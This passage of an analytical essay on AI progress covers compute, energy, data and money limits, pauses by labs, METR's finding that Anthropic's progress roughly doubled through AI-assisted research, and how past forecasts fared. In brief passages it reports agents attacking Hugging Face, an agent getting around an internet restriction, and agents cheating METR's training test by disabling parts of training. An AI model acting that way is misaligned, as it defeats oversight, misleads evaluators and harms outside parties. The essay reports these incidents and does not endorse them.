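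- The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute.
- Better chips would make it four times as energy-efficient, and calculating with shorter numbers would double that again.
- Training for three times as long would spread the energy over more days and cut the power needed at any moment to a third.
- The result is 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24, or about 6 GW.

If training runs don't get longer, they would need about 17 GW of power. Epoch AI's later work with the Electric Power Research Institute gives nearly the same range, 4 to 16 GW. In spring 2026 the largest AI site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW, roughly what a very large aluminium smelter uses.

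Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of power in 2025 and forecasts internally that it will reach the "low double-digit" range in 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied American company would have about 10 GW by 2030. If OpenAI meets its own forecast, it will reach that level three years earlier, although only part of the power would go to any one training run.

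Cost is unlikely to stop AI companies from getting enough power. Epoch AI expected the power supply for a 2030 training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if the AI company had to pay for new power stations. A company that has already bought the chips loses more by leaving them idle than by paying double for electricity.

Time and politics are bigger obstacles. In 2024, a company could build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new plant waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a long transmission line took about ten. Companies can avoid part of the delay by building data centers next to a power station. Amazon tried this at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where it had contracted for up to 960 megawatts. Two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

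The disputes will probably get worse as AI uses more electricity. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if they keep selling at the current rate. Another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%, which would require a huge building programme and local residents willing to accept it.

### Data

Data was the least certain of Epoch AI's four limits. In 2024, the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web contained about 500 trillion. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training with four times the compute takes twice as much text. Going from 15 trillion to 500 trillion takes about five doublings, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the text would run out around 2029.

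The date when developers run out of text doesn't change much even if the estimate of the web's size is badly wrong. If they could use only the 100 trillion tokens in existing public collections, they would run out in 2027. The 2 quadrillion tokens in a high-end estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI would last until 2031. Their paper put the date between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can also train on images and video. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI guessed that each image or second was worth about 22 tokens of text. That adds around 400 trillion tokens, though it isn't clear how much training on images and video improves a model's abilities in areas like law or programming.

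Another option is to have models write the training data. In Epoch AI's example, a model uses ten times the usual compute to reason step by step, and its answers become as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. A developer then trains a bigger model on these answers. Writing the data takes about as much compute as the training, so the total doubles. With compute growing fourfold a year, the doubling causes a one-off delay of six months.

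In 2024 nobody had shown that pretraining on model-generated data worked at the largest scale. Models can also get worse when trained on too much of their own output, though training only on answers that a program has checked reduces that danger. 80,000 Hours thinks that reinforcement learning on checkable problems largely solves the data shortage, because the models generate the data.

That seems right for mathematics and code. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 also shows that a shortage of text hadn't stopped progress by then. In other fields, reliable results can take much longer to collect. A drug trial, for example, takes years.

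### Money

Suppose the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion, the cost of the largest run triples every year, and the company paying for it has revenue of $40 billion in 2026. The $1 billion is a round guess, slightly above the figure implied by an estimate in the 80,000 Hours review that a run in 2028 would cost about $6 billion. The table shows the first year the largest run would cost at least a fifth of the company's revenue, and the first year it would cost all of it.

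| Yearly revenue growth | A fifth of revenue | All revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 100% | 2032 | 2036 |
| 200% (tripling) | Never | Never |

The middle column is more realistic, because a company can hardly spend all its revenue on one run when it also has to serve customers, pay staff and test ideas. The growth in the last two rows also can't continue for long. A company that had $40 billion in revenue in 2026 and doubled it every year would earn $41 trillion in 2036, more than a third of what the world produces today. If revenue levelled off at $1 trillion a year instead, the largest run would cost more than a full year's revenue by 2033.

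For now, revenue is growing fast enough. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that total frontier AI revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

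Compute bills are rising about as quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

OpenAI's bill is therefore larger than its revenue, and investors have to cover the difference. If both triple every year, so does the gap. With $50 billion of spending and $40 billion of revenue in 2026, the gap would be $10 billion that year, $90 billion in 2028 and $810 billion in 2030, not counting salaries. Investors willing to supply $10 billion may not have $810 billion. OpenAI could close the gap by earning more from each unit of compute, or by letting its compute grow more slowly than its revenue.

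The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have more money, but they are also nearing a limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion from the long-run trend for the large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies together would be investing more than their businesses bring in. They would then have to fund further growth by borrowing, drawing on savings or raising their profits.

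Epoch AI estimates worldwide investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The big cloud companies' investment has grown by roughly 60% a year, quadrupling in about three years. If total AI investment grew at that rate, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, around 6% of the world economy. Investment reached a comparable scale in the railway booms of the nineteenth century, which also ruined many investors.

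Prices suggest that in 2026 the supply of chips was a tighter limit than money. The cost of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found in the spring that it had risen by 30% in four months. When prices rise, a company that triples its spending gets less than three times the computing power.

### Why growth should slow around 2030

Much of the recent growth in compute came from taking a larger share of existing resources. Chipmakers shifted capacity from phone chips to AI chips, memory makers converted their production lines, and training runs took up more of the year. The laboratories can still grow somewhat this way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But even if they took all of it, their compute would grow only three- to fivefold, which is about one year's growth at recent rates.

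80,000 Hours expects the growth of compute to start slowing after 2028 for these reasons, and research to slow too. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000, which is more than the number of people who can do this work.

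The next table shows the effects of such a slowdown, assuming that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal progress. The first row gives the recent rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Time to make two years' progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 6.1 years |

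These results fall within the ranges 80,000 Hours gives of three to five years if only compute growth slows and five to seven if research workforce growth slows too. Progress would continue in every row, but in the last row it would be about a third as fast as now.

The timing of a slowdown in compute growth is less certain than the slowdown itself. TSMC invested only about $150 billion over five years, so if AI were earning trillions, TSMC's customers could pay for far more factories than anyone now plans. They would have to decide several years ahead, however, because ASML's suppliers can't double their output at short notice. Alternatively, AI could do enough of the research to make up for scarce researchers and slower growth in compute.

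Ord expects the slowdown earlier, and in a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum he predicted that progress would slow appreciably from 2027. This is consistent with his argument that reinforcement learning could grow faster than total training compute only while it was a small part of that total. Epoch AI has disputed his view that long reasoning will stay expensive. Its *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030.

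Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because growth can slow a lot and still be exponential. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, while methods kept improving threefold, progress would be about a quarter slower. Ord would call that appreciable, and Epoch AI's forecast would still hold. The 15 months without a new record site give Ord some support, but the spending figures from November 2026 show OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills still growing three- and fourfold a year.

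### Deliberate limits

Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose, as OpenAI did briefly in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access.

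These pauses had little visible effect on the overall pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi describes as the latest frontier model.

Dario Amodei wants something more lasting. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI has since agreed to some form of them. thezvi reports that the second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", sets out five things that AI legislation should include. Evaluators slow development only if a company has agreed to stop when they find a problem, or if a law forces it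 to.

Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI is more specific. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The condition for crossing it might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He hasn't named a value for the limit. If it were set just above a loss of 0.70, where he expects the next new abilities to appear, it would take effect soon, because OpenAI's unreleased model is already at about 0.73.

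Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting compute, because a company can't get past a loss limit by becoming more efficient. If methods improve threefold a year, a company with a fixed amount of compute can still train a much better model every year. But Pachocki admits that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning, so a company at the limit could keep scaling up reinforcement learning and inference, as OpenAI did while its loss was flat. Developers would also have to agree on a shared test, since each now measures loss on different text.

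Any binding limit faces powerful opponents. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump, the US president, vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that a slowdown would make less valuable. thezvi calls Huang's stance adversarial and relays reports that when Huang testified to Congress, he mostly said he didn't know or couldn't recall. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei and Pachocki both want rules that cover everyone.

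Many forecasts leave this possibility out. AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption, and Epoch AI's 2024 study covered what was feasible, not what companies would choose or governments would allow. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within a few years, but only "absent a major pause". If that figure is right, and there is a one-in-four chance of a pause long enough to prevent those effects, the overall chance is 30%.

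## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as before October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. But Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from the public version, and two economists think higher spending explains a good part of the speedup. Even if the pace did double, that wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself, which depends on whether better models add research effort faster than good ideas get harder to find.

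### When the loop feeds itself

Researchers find better methods, which produce better models from the same compute. Those models help with the research, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement also takes more work than the last.

Suppose methods double in efficiency in eight months, which is roughly what threefold growth a year implies, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. (The 1.5 is a guess, but not a wild one. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and 2025. If methods improved threefold a year over that time, they doubled about six times, which works out at 1.44 times the staff per doubling.)

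If a company stops adding people and computers, any increase in research effort must come from better models. The loop then sustains itself only if each doubling in efficiency raises research effort by more than 1.5 times. The table shows one case above that threshold and one below it.

| Effort after each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 8 months | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 66 months |
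| 2 times as much | 8 months | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 24 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. In the second, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating. Taken literally, the second row implies infinitely many doublings within 32 months, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the acceleration.

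The weaker loop still matters because companies keep adding people and computers. If they add enough to multiply research effort by 1.5 every eight months, that exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and methods keep doubling every eight months without any help from AI. With the weaker loop, the doubling time shrinks and then settles at 4.4 months. Over 4.4 months, the company's own growth multiplies effort by 1.25 and better models multiply it by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.5.

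Methods then improve 1.8 times as fast as before, but they don't keep accelerating. If the company's own growth later halved, the pace would halve too, to 0.9 times the original. So a speedup in progress could be the start of a runaway loop or the effect of a weak loop that is about to level off.

### What METR measured

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study. They held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

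The team had not expected a big acceleration. METR explains that one would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress relies on growing compute, so any other input would have to grow remarkably to make a difference. As a rough calculation, if effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, progress at 1.9 times that pace means growth of 12^1.9, or about 112-fold. If compute still supplies only fourfold growth, methods have to supply 28-fold growth instead of the usual threefold.

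METR's main instrument was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several different numbers came out of it:

- The scores of Anthropic's own models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gives 1.4.
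- METR's overall judgement, which also takes in the interviews and the redacted data, is about 2, and the team wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval covers only the noise in one particular analysis. The second range is wider because it accounts for the choice of analysis. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would presumably make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies, rather than the 1.9, would be misleading. OpenAI's version of the index has sped up only slightly, if at all, which makes it more likely that part of the change is specific to Anthropic.

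### A steeper line or a single jump

The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. dprkay had expected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by a moderate acceleration from using it internally. dprkay found that this fits the data quite well if the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the slope before, while a jump with no acceleration afterwards doesn't fit.

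This matters for forecasts because a steeper slope keeps adding gains over time, while moving to a larger class of model gives a company a single gain, which it can repeat only by building an even larger class.

The unreleased models also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair consists of different versions of the same pretrained model. If that's right, the two unreleased models are closer to repeat measurements than to new evidence.

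METR worries that the baseline may have been slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the frontier. A company that is behind can copy what already works elsewhere. But Anthropic's baseline of 15 points a year is about what Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier after 2024, so it wasn't slow by industry standards if the two indices use similar units. If the true baseline had been 20 points a year, the acceleration would be 1.45 times instead of 1.9.

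The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of its benchmarks. METR says the focus on such tasks could exaggerate the real improvement, but it also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of it is AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, so if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

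Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says on an 80,000 Hours podcast that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may instead have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted. A breakthrough appears to have sped up progress before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI introduced the first of these in 2024, so much of the switch to them falls inside METR's baseline period and can't easily explain a further change after October 2025. But it does show that AI progress can speed up a great deal for reasons other than AI doing the research.

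The timing casts some doubt on the 80% figure. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the line first steepened in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. If the other causes had persisted while AI's contribution grew, the line should have bent upwards again during 2026. It could have stayed straight at twice the old slope only if the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, and Rodriguez's account suggests something like it. There may also have been a second bend that can't be seen because Anthropic has built too few models. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

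Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although they do not settle how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding does not necessarily contradict METR's, because training compute is only one of the things a laboratory buys. Anthropic could have spent its extra money on staff, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or small experiments.

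Anthropic could also have spent the money on running Claude. An economist adding up inputs would count that money as spending, while METR would count the resulting research as AI's contribution, and both would be right. The two accounts conflict only over the rest of the spending. If that explains, say, half of the acceleration, METR's 80% is too high. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what it spends on agents for research separately from what it spends on people and experiments.

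Pachocki's account of OpenAI's gains, which gives automation a smaller part, doesn't contradict METR either, since it concerns a different company.

### From a faster researcher to a faster laboratory

Estimates of how much AI helps at Anthropic range from 2-fold to 12-fold, mostly because they measure different things. The largest is the productivity gain reported by staff using the best internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The eightfold rise in merged code measures output in one activity, and METR's index measures how fast the models improve.

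A 12-fold speedup on part of the work can yield only a 2-fold speedup overall. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole job takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the original time. Making that 55% instantaneous would only raise the overall speedup to 2.2-fold. To go much further, AI has to help with the remaining 45%, which at a laboratory probably includes choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run.

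Limited computing power also holds back faster researchers. If a laboratory has twice as many ideas to test but no more computing power, it must either leave half untested or test each on a smaller scale. So doubling researchers' output should normally speed up progress by less than a factor of two. For this reason, Todd doubted in spring 2026 that AI's help, though noticeable, was enough to speed up progress greatly.

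That makes METR's result puzzling, because the index suggests that the pace itself doubled. Either AI was making researchers much more than twice as productive by October, or it was also saving compute, or METR credited AI with gains that came from something else. The redacted evidence may well be relevant here.

#### Assistance and autonomy

Anthropic's researchers told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. On its own, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

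METR's own experiment with autonomous agents had less impressive results. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already done an estimated $250,000 worth of work to improve. The Decoder reports that METR calculated how much one could spend on each agent before hiring a person would be better value. For the best agents, this was in the low thousands of dollars, or about 1% of the cost of the human work. One reviewer admired a clever low-level change by GPT-5.5 but dismissed most of the other changes as adjusting settings. Some agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

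METR's result is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic. METR ran that test on older models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it is weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using by October. The test also measured agents working alone, while the doubling came mostly from people working with agents.

Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development describes a middle stage, in which Claude "leads" some of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. The post put that share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

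#### What OpenAI's success rates imply

OpenAI's two *Research acceleration* reports, from September and November, give the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided. They don't directly measure how much faster the company is moving, but we can estimate that from the share by assuming that a researcher hands every task to an agent, spends a fifth of the time the task normally takes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed.

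| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% success, 3% faster | 46% success, 35% faster |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% success, 7% slower | 35% success, 18% faster |

On these assumptions, delegating the longer tasks wasted time in March and saved it in October. At 80% success, the researcher would work 2.5 times as fast. A fairly steady rise in success rates can therefore produce a gain that seems sudden, which may partly explain why so many people were surprised in 2026.

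The calculations understate how much time agents can save, since researchers can choose which tasks to delegate, correct an agent halfway through, or run several at once. But they leave out the time it takes to explain a task. Even so, they suggest that OpenAI's figures are compatible with a substantial speed-up for researchers, though well short of the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff reported. Naam's point that agents are unreliable on long tasks doesn't rule this out, because an unreliable agent still saves time if someone can check its work quickly enough.

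### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a few cases Anthropic had already withheld relevant information from METR because it was too sensitive.

McCandlish defended the redactions, according to ETV Bharat, by saying that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

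McCandlish's reason is serious if the methods work, since publishing them would help everyone accelerate. But it applies less well to publishing a single yearly figure for algorithmic progress, which would let outsiders test METR's conclusion without revealing the methods.

Seeing the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, though. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Some of the METR team still disagreed with each other at the end. Readers therefore have to trust a majority judgement based on data they can't see.

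There are still reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. That gives it a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but doesn't clearly push its estimate higher or lower.

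Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, so the study can't show whether safety research was getting its share of the speed-up.

### The line Anthropic drew for itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the company crosses this line when two conditions hold:

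- It observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez says that by the time this threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development and to make its models harder to steal.

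Anthropic's estimates of the speedup have been near the twofold threshold for months. In August its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In September the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

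These numbers hardly conflict. They all lie within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and nobody can measure the pace of progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. But they gave different impressions, since a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could have pictured a factor of 1.2. KSL reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further, concluding from the public report that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

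She is probably right if the policy is a safety measure, because a company that waits until it is certain of a doubling will take its precautions too late. As a statement of fact, her claim has closer to even odds of being true. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, which could be higher than the average METR used.

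In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. In the autumn, METR found roughly this kind of acceleration.

### How strong the loop would have to be

In the simple model above, the strength of the loop is the share of the extra effort required for the next doubling that better models supply. Both amounts are measured in logarithms, so if better models multiply effort by 1.2 and the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much effort, the strength is log 1.2 / log 1.5, or 45%. If a company's own inputs keep growing at their old rate, methods eventually improve 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as before. The last column assumes that compute keeps growing fourfold a year, so only progress from methods speeds up.

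| Strength of the loop | Speed of improvement in methods | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 67% | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 100% or more | no limit | no limit |

Naam estimated in a September 2026 essay that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. If he means strength in roughly this sense, the loop's current strength is 10% to 20%, and any acceleration would be hard to notice. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a strength of 40% to just over 80%, if all the acceleration came from AI. Differences in definition probably can't account for this disagreement, because even if AI caused only a quarter of a doubling, the strength would be about 36%.

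The table assumes that the pace has already settled. If it is still rising, the loop is stronger than the table implies, possibly above 100%. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made two years' progress in the year to October 2026. If, for example, the next two years' worth took six months, the two after that three months, and so on, total progress would become infinite in October 2027.

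That calculation assumes from one observed halving that the halvings will continue for ever. In the weak version of the loop, the first speed-up looks the same, but the pace then levels off. Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, avoids infinities by extending Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. It has Claude leading most internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly near-full automation by the end of that year. The last few per cent could take much longer to automate than the first 26 if they are the parts that need judgement. The technical workers in METR's survey expected a much smaller change, with AI's boost to the value of their work rising from 2-fold in March 2026 to 2.5-fold a year later.

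METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Infobae notes that METR isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The conclusion fits the outlook for supplies of chips and power, which can probably keep growing fast until about 2028. But finding no barrier to further progress is weaker than finding no barrier to further acceleration, because in the weak loop progress continues but stops getting faster.

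Anthropic's index should help separate the two cases during 2027. If the loop is weak and has settled, the index should keep its recent pace and rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027. A rise of nearly 60 points would mean the pace had doubled again, which would be very hard to explain by hiring or a slow baseline.

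## How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have already faced many tests like the one Anthropic's index will provide in 2027. Most underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and superforecasters expected less progress than domain experts did. Company leaders usually predicted advances too early. Sceptics' forecasts have been most accurate on jobs, the wider economy and reliability.

### The 2022 tournament

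In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. These include questions about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

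| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group gave even odds to any of the four. The experts came closer, but possibly just because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. They also expected more from green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real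 figure was 0.01 million.

The superforecasters' habit of discounting specialists' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which suits these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasting AI by extending curves, whether the forecaster works inside or outside a laboratory.

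### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, has asked newer questions since June 2025. The table compares each group's median forecast with the outcome so far. (Dashes mark medians that the published summaries leave out.)

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
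| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | – | – | 33% within weeks of the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $105 billion by August 2026 |

On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. They also find that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts across the panel's early questions, so the superforecasters' median for FrontierMath, which is missing, was probably no more accurate.

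The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, looks even further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 33% for the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But according to a reader's comment on the post, the relevant set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI models could solve. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of the same size. The forecast was too low on either figure, but the small number of problems makes the error look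 larger than it was.

The time-horizon question hardly separates the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year. Naam puts the same model at four hours, which would exceed all three groups' forecasts. The question stays open until the end of December, but the record can't fall unless METR revises it.

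Revenue also grew faster than the panel forecast. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown 3.5-fold, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. But Todd, who is on the panel, gave a median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies at the end of 2026, which now looks too high.

A misleading starting figure can make a forecast look too cautious when it wasn't. Most of the panel expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American working hours by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. The survey had told them that the share in 2024 was 2%, so they were predicting that it would double. But a newer version of the study behind that figure puts the 2024 share at 4.1%. From there to 5.7% is growth of about 40%. The panel underestimated how much people were using AI and *overestimated* how fast its use was spreading.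 (The 4.1% is the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the growth figure is rough.)

### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

Not everyone was too cautious about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This is the group that was very close on FrontierMath and too low on the hacking test Cybench. Epoch AI also scored them on these measures:

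| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
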